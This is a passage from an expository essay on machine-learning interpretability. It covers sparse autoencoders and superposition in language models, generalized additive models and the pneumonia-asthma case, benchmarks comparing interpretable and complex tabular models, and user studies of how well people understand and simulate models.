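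The argument's first premise, that units mix their inputs, therefore does not establish the third. Separating the inputs, as Tsang and colleagues did with NIT, would not by itself stop features from sharing units either.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer stores features as overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions from the activations alone. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the original network's activations using only a few directions at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) applied this tool to GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI.

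1. **Record activations.** Run a large collection of text through the model and save the vector h at one place, such as the residual stream at layer 8, for every token.
2. **Encode.** Compute a list of numbers f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc). Each number is the activation of one latent, the name for a hidden unit of the autoencoder. There are usually many more latents than numbers in h.
3. **Decode.** Reconstruct the vector as ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the full set of directions is the dictionary.
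4. **Train.** Adjust the autoencoder's weights to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).
5. **Interpret.** Look at the text that activates each latent most and describe what it has in common. Because there are thousands of latents, researchers often have a language model write the descriptions.

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes most latents to zero. Researchers fix the length of every column of W_dec at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink f and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making the description any simpler. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each token, often with k = 32.

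The triangle shows why a penalty helps to find the right directions. If the dictionary contains w₁, w₂ and w₃, the penalty for a point produced by a single feature is 1 × λ. A dictionary of directions along the axes could also reproduce every point, but the penalty for feature 2, which lies at (−0.5, 0.87), would be (0.5 + 0.87) × λ, or 37% more.

The largest dictionary that Leask and colleagues studied for GPT-2 Small had 98,304 latents, of which about 44 were active on a typical token. Replacing the model's real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions preserved 98% of the predictive performance that would be lost by setting those activations to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers have extracted millions of features from language models in this way. Many of these features respond to a single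 concept much more cleanly than neurons do, and changing some of them changes the model's behaviour as their descriptions suggest. This is good evidence against the strong form of the third premise.

### Different dictionaries from the same network

A dictionary of readable directions is less informative if another run would have produced a different one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Because the order of latents is arbitrary, they matched latents one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. This threshold is fairly generous,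 since it allows the directions to differ by up to about 46 degrees.

The two dictionaries for a feedforward layer in Pythia 160M, a small open language model, each had 32,768 latents and shared only 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, dictionaries of about 131,000 latents shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other run. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but many unshared ones were readable too, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

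The overlap increased with longer training and fell as the dictionary grew. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% agreement. The overlap was higher for autoencoders trained with the penalty in step 4 than for those that kept the k largest latents. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2026 result that the subspaces occupied by groups of latents are reproducible even when the individual latents are not.

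Leask and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes differ partly because small ones leave out features that larger ones include. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". On text that activated this latent, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's.

Large dictionaries tend to combine features that a small one keeps apart. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each feature, and use two of them to represent a blue square. If each has an activation of 1 and their directions are at right angles, the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the activations, is 2λ. A dictionary with nine latents could have one for each combination, including "blue square".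 Because that latent's direction must have length 1, it needs an activation of √2 to produce the same reconstruction, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower with the nine combinations than with the six separate features.

To test for this, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so "Einstein" may be more than the sum of its parts. Elhage and colleagues had assumed that "cat" and "car" are features and that "cat plus car" is a mixture of two, although they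 could not find a definition of a feature that fully satisfied them. The loss of a sparse autoencoder does not separate features from mixtures in the same way.

The penalty can also make a latent's description wrong. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words that start with S. It may not activate on "short" because a more specific latent for that word activates instead. Someone who relied on the general latent to find words starting with S would miss "short".

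### Readable features in untrained networks

Readable features are weak evidence that a network has learned something. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models' activations. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated them.

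In many settings, these scores were about as good for the random models as for the trained ones. The scores were close to chance in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. The random models probably scored about as well as the trained ones because text already has a sparse structure, since most words are rare, and random layers preserve that structure.

However, the latents from random and trained models differed in a way the scores did not measure. Those from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if the model were computing more abstract features. The gap in scores was also larger for small models, and earlier work on chess-playing transformers found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues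 concluded that a high average score cannot establish that autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models, but they did not rule out that autoencoders do.

### When the concept is already known

Researchers often know which concept they are looking for, such as whether a text is in French. They can then collect labelled examples and train a probe, usually a logistic regression that predicts the label from the model's activations. The probe's weights give a direction for that concept. Barez and colleagues consider such supervised methods more direct, and possibly more reliable, for concepts chosen in advance. They also report that autoencoders with better reconstructions do not reliably perform better on practical tasks, and they recommend comparing autoencoders with simpler baselines when safety is at stake.

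Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that the method is for exploration. A probe can only find a concept that somebody has thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may reveal one that nobody expected. Peng, Movva and colleagues took this position in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size of the dictionary to suit the task. These are reasonable defences of the tool, but accepting them means no longer expecting it to produce the one true list of a network's features.

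### The position in 2026

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough units for all its features, and that sparse autoencoders can find readable directions where there is no superposition. They advise researchers to treat an autoencoder's dictionary of features as one approximate description among several, to report how much it changes between runs, and to test how switching a feature off affects the model's behaviour.

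Directions may not always be the right unit either. In GPT-2, the vectors for the days of the week form a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along a direction pointing at Monday, so the feature needs at least two dimensions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that lengthening a vector without changing its direction can switch units in later layers on or off, so the effect of a direction may change with its strength. There is also some renewed support for neurons as the unit. Barez and colleagues mention recent findings that the wide hidden layers inside a transformer's feedforward blocks are more interpretable as they stand than its narrower vectors.

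Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the layer carries the same information, and one who finds a pattern across a layer should check whether a few neurons explain the behaviour just as well.

The third premise is therefore false if it means that no part of a network has a meaning, because people have interpreted many neurons and directions and confirmed some of those interpretations by experiment. The argument requires only the weaker claim that nobody can assemble an account of the whole network from such parts, which still stands. The dictionaries found so far leave some of each activation unexplained and divide the rest differently from one run to the next.

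## Additive models: keeping each feature's contribution separate

Sparse autoencoders are used to separate features that a trained network has stored together. An additive model avoids the problem by keeping its input features separate, except sometimes for a few chosen pairs. It can represent fewer patterns than a deep network, but a person can study its parts one at a time and add them up to get the model's exact output.

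### From weights to curves

A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight in a regression with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

E[y] is the model's estimate of the average outcome for cases with these features. When the outcome is yes or no, this is the probability p of a yes, and the link function g usually converts it to log odds. For an outcome like a house price, g can leave the number unchanged. β₀ is a constant, and each f is a shape function, the curve the model learns for one feature. If every curve is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear or logistic regression. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes linear models as a special case of GAMs, and points-based risk scores as a special case of linear models.

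A curve can represent patterns that a single weight can't, such as a risk that stays flat until age 50 and then climbs. But the effect of one feature still can't depend on the value of another, so no GAM can reproduce an interaction such as XOR, however flexible its curves are.

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore added terms for selected pairs of features and named the result GA2M:

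g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second sum covers only the chosen pairs. Pairs are a natural place to stop because one can still plot a function of two features as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the size of the contribution. The NIT networks described earlier belong to the same family but allow larger groups of features.

### Fitting the curves

Statisticians traditionally built the curves from splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly. A procedure called backfitting adjusts one curve at a time to fit what the others leave unexplained, and cycles through the features until the curves stop changing.

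The explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses small decision trees instead. It came from Microsoft Research, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a leading example of a model that is open to inspection. People usually run it through the open-source package InterpretML. Training works roughly as follows:

1. Start with the same prediction for every case.
2. Take one feature and fit a small tree, which may use only that feature, to the current errors. Add a small fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve.
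3. Do the same for the next feature, and keep cycling through all of them.
4. Rank the possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they could explain, and fit terms for the top k. Choose k by testing on data kept out of training.
5. Repeat the process on random resamples of the training data and average the results, which is called bagging. The variation between resamples gives error bars for each curve.

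An accurate model of this kind can need millions of trees, as Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural Additive Models*. But each tree for age uses only age as its input, so these trees add up to one curve, and nobody has to read them individually.

Agarwal and colleagues replaced the trees with neural networks. A neural additive model (NAM) has a separate network for each feature, for example with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. It adds up the networks' outputs, and backpropagation trains them all together. Ordinary ReLU units tended to learn curves that were too smooth, missing sudden jumps in the data, so the researchers designed a unit that computes φ(eʷ(x − b)), where φ is the activation function. With w = 5, x − b is multiplied by about 148, so a modest weight can produce an almost vertical step.

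The weights inside a NAM are as hard to read as those in any other network. A hidden unit in the third layer of the network for age combines 64 units from the layer below, and its weights mean nothing on their own. But the model is readable because each of its networks takes a single number as input, so a graph can show everything the network does. Meaningless weights alone therefore don't make a network unreadable. An ordinary network can't be graphed this way because its output depends jointly on many inputs.

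### Centring, plotting and editing

The training data can't determine how high each curve in a GAM should sit. Adding 5 to the curve for age and subtracting 5 from the curve for blood pressure changes no prediction, but it makes age appear to raise everyone's risk. To prevent this, researchers subtract from each curve its average over the training data and add that average to the constant. A positive value then means that the feature raises the log odds compared with the average case, and a negative value means that it lowers them.

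Centring also makes it safe to remove a term, because deleting a curve that averages zero leaves the average log odds unchanged. The average probability can change slightly, because the relationship between log odds and probability is not linear. For example, suppose that all patients start with log odds of −2.2, and a term raises the log odds by 0.3 for half of them and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half. The average probability is 10.3% with the term and 10.0% without it.

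To make a prediction, one reads a value off each graph and adds the values to a constant. With a baseline risk of 10%, the constant is about −2.2. In the pneumonia model described below, being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the patient's other terms sum to zero, the total is at least −0.85, which is a probability of at least about 30%. Someone who thinks a curve is wrong can redraw part of it without changing the other terms' contributions. In an ordinary network, changing one weight in a middle layer can affect the response to every feature.

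### The rule about asthma

In the mid-1990s, an organisation called Cost-Effective HealthCare funded a large project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for people who don't need a hospital. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers on the project decided that the networks were too risky for real patients, and chose logistic regression.

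The decision followed from a pattern that another system, which produced readable rules, had learned. In its training data, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. But a model that used the pattern to decide whom to admit could send asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive.

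The researchers were sure that the networks had learned the same thing from the same data, and they knew of several fixes, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining the networks without asthmatic patients. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team couldn't know what else needed fixing without a way to interpret the networks.

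The logistic regression, too, had learned that asthma lowers risk. Because the model was readable, the researchers could see this error as a negative weight and change the weight to zero or to a positive number.

### The 2015 model

Two decades later, Caruana and his new colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a GA2M. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died, and had 46 features for each. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. There are 1,035 possible pairs of 46 features, and the model used 10 of them, so it had 56 terms. The same paper applied the method to a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It gives these AUCs:

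| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The additive models did at least as well as the two tree methods, but the comparison leaves out the neural networks that the project had rejected. According to the paper's text, neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put their AUC at about 0.863, slightly above the GA2M's. The study therefore shows that a readable model can come close to the networks' performance, but not that it would have matched it.

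Much of the GA2M's gain over logistic regression came from learning its curves from the data. The logistic regression used age bands and other ranges that medical experts had chosen. When the researchers gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, roughly two thirds of its lead.

Like the earlier models, the GA2M learned that asthma lowers risk, and it learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. As with asthma, Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers on the original project had not noticed the lung disease or chest pain patterns, so the worry about undiscovered problems was reasonable.

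Other graphs exposed oddities in the data, including one in heart rate that an accuracy score would not have revealed. The curve was high for very slow and very fast rates but flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute, because the dataset contained no recorded rates in that range. For 91% of patients the heart rate was 0, which apparently meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it.

Finding a suspicious term is easier than deciding what to put in its place. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises risk. But if nearly all the asthmatics in the data received intensive care, the data can't show how dangerous pneumonia is for an asthmatic who stays at home, so the size of the correction has to come from medical knowledge.

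### When there are 4,456 terms

The model for the second task was much larger. It used 3,956 features, including laboratory results, drugs and earlier visits, and was trained on data from 195,901 patients. It had 4,456 terms, one for each feature and 500 for pairs of features, out of 7.8 million possible pairs. Nobody will study 4,456 graphs. Rudin, who usually defends readable models, cites the estimate that people can handle only about seven things at once. By that standard, even 56 graphs are too many to consider together.

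Caruana and colleagues reply that one can explain a patient's prediction by sorting the terms by how much they contribute to that patient's risk. They estimate that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. In their example, the model gave one patient a 92.6% chance of returning to hospital. The six largest terms were all for drugs, including three used in chemotherapy, two that suppress the immune system and one for nausea. A doctor would recognise from these terms that the patient's cancer treatment was going badly.

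These six terms add 1.54 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7. Moving from the average risk of 8.91% to 92.6% takes an increase of about 4.9 in the log odds, so the six terms account for less than a third of the increase and the other 4,450 account for the rest. The short list gives accurate contributions for the terms it includes, unlike an explanation that only approximates a network, but it covers only a small part of the calculation.

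Sorting also doesn't show what else the model might have learned, which was the concern that decided the pneumonia case. Anyone who suspects a problem with asthma can find the relevant terms among thousands and check them, which is an advantage over a network. But finding a problem that nobody suspects requires looking through the graphs, and in a model this large, people probably won't look at most of them.

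### How far to trust a curve

A graph can describe a model correctly and still mislead people about the data, because other graphs would have fitted about as well. Correlated features are a common cause. In the readmission model, the largest terms for another high-risk patient were for the number of hospital stays ever, in the last 12 months, in the last 6 months and in the last 3 months. A stay last week counts towards all four, so some of the contribution could be moved from one term to another with little effect on the model's predictions. The four terms' total of 1.11 is therefore more trustworthy than its division among them.

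Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing features and retraining would change the graphs of the remaining features. The error bars from bagging give some warning of unstable curves, which vary between resamples. But every resample uses the same features and fitting method, so the error bars can't show how the graphs would look with different features or another method.

Correlation also limits what editing can achieve. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used an EBM and answers to a US health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack. The model found 89.0% of the cases among men but only 75.4% among women. Setting every term involving sex to zero reduced the average gap over repeated runs from 0.128 to 0.043. The remaining third presumably came from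 other features that differ between men and women. Adding a separate constant for each sex reduced the gap to 0.010, but so did two methods that would work on a black box, including using a different threshold for each group.

Pair terms bring a further ambiguity, because a single-feature curve and a pair term can exchange content. For any numbers a and b,

x₁x₂ = (x₁ − a)(x₂ − b) + bx₁ + ax₂ − ab

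When a and b are both 0, the function is a pure interaction with no separate effects. When both are 3, each feature's separate effect is a line with a slope of 3 and the heat map looks different, but the predictions are identical. Shifting every term to an average of zero doesn't remove this ambiguity, because it changes only the constants.

One solution is to require the pair term to average zero over each feature, whatever the value of the other. If the two features are independent, a and b must then be their average values. But this makes the separate effects depend on which patients are in the data. The line for x₂ has a slope of 2 in a hospital where x₁ averages 2, and a slope of 5 in one where x₁ averages 5, although the function is the same in both. A GA2M follows a simpler convention. It fits the single-feature curves first, as closely as it can, and then fits the pair terms to what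 remains.

In either case, a reader has to consider all the terms that include a feature together. In the pneumonia model, the curve for age rises steeply after 66. The heat map for age and cancer adds a lot of risk for the youngest patients with cancer and less for older ones. A doctor who looked only at the age curve would underestimate the danger to a 20-year-old with cancer. But the model has only a few such pairs, and a doctor can see which they are.

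The choice of fitting method also matters. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared many ways of fitting GAMs on real and simulated data. They found that equally accurate models could lead to different and even contradictory interpretations. Methods that used only a few features could miss patterns and be unfair to small groups. They judged tree-based GAMs the most trustworthy overall.

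In intensive care records, Agarwal and colleagues found that NAMs with their steep units learned much more jagged curves than NAMs with standard units, yet both scored about 0.829. In the pneumonia data, the GA2M shows small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86, while a spline model shows a smooth rise. Caruana and colleagues think the jump at 67 may be real, perhaps because retirement changed people's activity and health insurance, but that the one at 86 could be an artefact. The spline model was less accurate, which is evidence for some of the GA2M's extra detail but doesn't establish that any particular jump is real.

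Even a stable curve describes associations rather than causes. The asthma term is an example, and Caruana and colleagues say explicitly that their graphs are not causal. As with the earlier flu example, this limits what one can learn about patients, not what one can learn about the model. It is easy to confuse the two because a graph labelled "age" and "risk" looks like a medical finding.

### Rudin's argument about accuracy

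In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that much simpler models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data have a clear structure and meaningful features. She calls the common belief that readable models are necessarily less accurate a myth. For example, US courts use a proprietary system called COMPAS to predict whether people will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that three rules about age, sex and previous offences are just as accurate.

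Rudin also argues that readability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Performance improved more when the team interpreted the results, found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how it arose, and reprocessed it. The heart-rate finding in the pneumonia study is the kind of discovery that makes such corrections possible.

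The heart-attack survey supports the first part of the argument. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models on 442,067 people, after removing two features that were probably consequences of a diagnosis. The EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, compared with 0.8432 for a neural network and 0.8440 for the best model, TabICL. Even logistic regression reached 0.8405. Removing the two features had lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models.

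Results in *Neural Additive Models* were more mixed. The table gives scores for the first two tasks (higher is better) and errors for the last two (lower is better).

| Model | Deaths in intensive care (score) | Card fraud (score) | House prices (error) | Credit scores (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
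| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Deep network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The additive models performed about as well as the deep network on the two classification tasks, but the network's error on house prices was about 12% lower. The NAM's curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, but without a pair term the model applies the same jump to every house at that longitude, regardless of latitude. The NID experiments described earlier suggest that adding a few well-chosen interactions can close most of this gap.

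Individual datasets can favour either side, so a fair test needs many of them. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected 51 real datasets from 1,053 candidates and used Elo ratings, a system from chess, to compare 16 kinds of model. A model with a 400-point lead should beat its rival on about 10 datasets out of 11. A random forest with default settings is fixed at 1000. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the benchmark's leaderboard as it stood on June 10, 2026. The ratings below are for each model's best version. Ratings shift when new models join, so it is safest to compare them within a column.

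| Model | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | not included | 1673 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 1513 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 1433 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 1375 |
| EBM | 1292 | 1272 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 962 |

On the 2025 ratings, LightGBM would be expected to beat an EBM on about four datasets out of five. Elo doesn't measure the margin, so Erickson and colleagues also calculated how much lower the best method's error was than each model's, averaged over the datasets. The gap was 30.6% for linear models, 14.4% for the EBM, 8.3% for LightGBM and 6.4% for RealMLP, the best neural network. By this measure, moving from straight lines to curves and pairwise terms achieves about two thirds of the improvement from a linear model to RealMLP, and staying additive gives up the remaining third on average.

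Additive models have probably fallen further behind in accuracy since then. TabPFN-3 is a tabular foundation model, a transformer already trained on a huge number of tables, usually artificial ones. Given a new table, it takes the labelled rows as context and predicts the rest without further training. In June 2026 it was 401 points ahead of the EBM and 240 ahead of LightGBM. The leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), a November report, puts its successor, TabPFN-3.5, 449 points ahead of LightGBM. According to the technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), foundation models and automated systems that tune and combine several models held all ten top places. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) also reports that foundation models lead this and other public benchmarks.

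These models are also much harder to interpret than boosted trees. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) finds some readable structure in TabPFN's residual stream, but describes current understanding of how such models compute their predictions as very limited. The models' lead may also be smaller outside standard benchmarks. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets and found that trees and conventionally trained networks still performed best on very large tables and on test cases from new groups, such as a hospital absent from the training data. It did not include an additive model, so how EBMs compare under those conditions is an open question.

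Rudin's narrower claim, that interpretability does not always require a meaningful loss of accuracy, still holds, and the heart-attack survey is one clear example. But the evidence no longer supports the broader claim that complex models seldom do significantly better on structured data. On a typical dataset, an additive model chosen in 2026 will probably be somewhat less accurate than a complex one. Interpretable models also often perform similarly to one another. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs did only slightly better than most other interpretable methods on 79 classification datasets, though they were among the two best on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes.

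The benchmarks don't test Rudin's second argument. Erickson and colleagues used each dataset without improving its features, so nobody could read a model, correct the data and try again. A benchmark can even penalise a useful correction. The asthmatics in the pneumonia test data had also received intensive care, so a model corrected to treat asthma as dangerous would probably score slightly worse on them, even though it would be better for deciding whom to admit.

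### Pixels and words

All of this evidence comes from tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. A photograph is also stored as a list of numbers, but the brightness of one pixel has no fixed relation to what the picture shows. If a deer moves slightly to the left, nearly every curve in an additive model receives a different value, although the animal is the same. In the NIT experiments, an additive model could tell photographs of cats from photographs of deer fairly well, though not as well as an ordinary network. But its explanation would consist of 3,072 curves, none of which would describe antlers or ears. Allowing pairs could add as many as 4.7 million heat maps, each for two pixel values.

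Words have meanings, but they change one another's effects. If an additive model scores how favourable a review is, adding "not" must change the score by the same amount and in the same direction whether it comes before "good" or "bad". So if "not good" scores lower than "good", "not bad" must score lower than "bad". Adding a term for each pair of words would fix this example, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, and many phrases depend on three or more words or on their order.

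Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but thinks a vision model can be interpretable in some ways without losing any accuracy. One possibility is an additive model of higher-level features, such as whether a picture contains antlers. People could easily read its curves, but something would first have to compute those features from the pixels. If a deep network did this, the mixing would happen inside that network. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that an additive model is interpretable only if its features are interpretable.

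## Whether people can use models that are open to inspection

An additive model's graphs show everything it does, but people may still misread them. Calling a model simulatable or intelligible is a claim about what people can do with it, so researchers can test the claim by giving people the model and a task. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) noted in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that researchers often relied instead on whether a result made sense to them.

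The choice of task matters because a person might be able to predict a model's output without being able to tell when it is wrong, or the reverse. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) distinguishes these two abilities.

### Pricing apartments with a linear model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. Some saw a model that used two features and others saw one that used eight, and half of each group could see the weights. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and both models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary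 apartments, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. In the first experiment, people studied ten apartments along with the model's predictions and the actual prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

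People who could see the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. With eight features, seeing the weights seemed to make guesses less accurate. That group made the largest errors of all, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. The second experiment gave the same result. Anyone with a calculator and a few minutes could work out an eight-feature linear model's prediction exactly, so these errors reflect how people guess in practice rather than how accurate they could be.

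However, people who saw the simple, visible model followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though participants would have done better on average by copying the model. The third experiment recorded each person's estimate before and after they saw the model's prediction, and again found no significant difference in how far people moved towards it. Labelling the black box "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

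To test whether people noticed the model's mistakes, the researchers included apartments with odd layouts. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, because it counted every bathroom at full value regardless of the number of bedrooms. The table shows how seeing the weights affected people's ability to correct this apartment's price.

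| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Two-feature model only; half the people got a warning about odd layouts | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

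Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. This would explain why the harm disappeared when people had already priced the apartment or received a warning. The evidence comes from a few odd apartments and one kind of mistake, so the effect may not hold in other cases.

The researchers themselves, who were looking for flaws in the model, had found one by examining its weights. They designed the odd apartments after seeing how much the model added to the price for a bathroom, and they say this would have been harder with a black box.

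*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) provides a partial check using a different task, in which people tried to pick the more accurate of two models. The simplest explanation method, a linear regression, gave the best results, but the number of features had no detectable effect.

### Running a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested Lipton's definition of simulatability almost literally. They recruited 1,000 people online and asked each to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. For the regression and the network, a worksheet set out every multiplication and addition. The models had at most five input features, named by letters, and the networks had a hidden layer of only three units.

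After getting a yes-or-no answer from each model, people had to give its answer for a slightly different input. They could see their earlier calculations but had no new worksheet. The results below cover the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried to answer correctly. Someone guessing would get either question right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time.

| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
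|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

These scores are low for such small models. Assuming that everyone who couldn't run a model guessed, only about 27% of people could run the logistic regression and 20% the network. The difference between the two models' scores on the original input was not statistically significant, perhaps because their worksheets were so similar.

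When the input changed, people answered significantly less accurately about the network than about the logistic regression, and their answers about the network were no better than chance. This fits the argument from feature mixing, since one changed input can affect every hidden unit. But the networks also required more arithmetic, and some people spent over 30 minutes on one. Slack and colleagues had no other models of that size to compare, so they could not separate the effect of size from that of model type.

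Lage and colleagues studied how different kinds of complexity affect readers. They wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long over an answer. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check whether a given one was correct, or decide whether changing an input would change whether it was correct.

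People took about one second longer for each extra line of rules and about six seconds longer for each new concept (a combination of conditions that several rules used). Giving concepts names and separate definitions made people 8 to 13 seconds slower than writing the conditions out inside the rules. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, possibly because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. Like the intermediate results in a network, the concepts had to be worked out before they could be used, and this took people noticeable effort even with at most five concepts, all clearly defined.

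People also rate short models as easier to understand. In *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021), people rated a linear model with 14 features harder to understand than a model with six visible terms and an unexplained remainder that made up 10% of the prediction. But ratings measure how easy a model seems to understand, which may not match how easy it is.

### Data scientists and additive models

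Crowd workers have little reason to study a model closely, but data scientists do so for a living. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company each examine a model that predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned over $50,000. Six examined additive models from the InterpretML package. The other five examined boosted trees using SHAP, which divides the credit for a model's prediction among its input features. One of the researchers, Caruana, had promoted additive models for medicine.

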